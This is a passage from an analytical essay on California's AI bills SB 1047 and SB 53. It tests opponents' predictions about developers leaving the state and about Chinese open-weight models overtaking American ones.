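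This is a weak test of opponents' 2024 predictions, which were about a much stricter bill. A company that accepts SB 53's disclosure rules might still have moved, or kept its best model out of the state, to avoid SB 1047's liability and its ban on dangerous releases. Eleven months is also a short time to move a large research laboratory. Google's published complaint was only about how California ranked, so these events do not test it.

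Moving out of California might not have helped a company. According to CalMatters, Wiener said at the September 2025 hearing that SB 53 applied to anyone doing business in the state, as he had said of SB 1047. He added that, as far as he knew, all the large developers did business there.

The location argument has also weakened because other states have passed similar laws. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's, and Illinois requires audits that California does not. A developer that objects to these rules has less reason to single out California than it had in 2024. It has more reason to complain about a patchwork of state laws, but that was a separate argument, and moving would not solve the problem.

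### Why Chinese open models do not settle the argument

In August 2024, Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese open-weight models now lead American ones, even though the bill failed.

American open models therefore lost their lead even without SB 1047, the result Stoica had feared. Chinese developers were already close when he spoke. They had made three of the top six open models in Chatbot Arena, an evaluation method he had helped devise.

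SB 1047 might still have done harm by making the Chinese lead larger or bringing it about sooner. Nobody can check Stoica's prediction, because it was about what would happen if the bill became law. The bill's duties applied only to very expensive models, which spared most open-source developers, but those models are also the most likely to reach the top of a ranking. If Meta had stopped publishing its largest models for fear of liability, American developers would have had fewer entries at the top. To estimate the effect, we would need to know which releases the bill would have prevented and how good those models would have been.

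SB 53 is a poor test of whether SB 1047 would have reduced open releases, because it created no new liability for harm. Liability was Meta's main reason for expecting such a reduction under SB 1047.

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Stoica's prediction could have come true for reasons unrelated to the law. The law would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025, the month of DeepSeek's breakthrough. Opponents could have cited DeepSeek as early proof that they were right, although a law only a few weeks old could hardly have caused its success.
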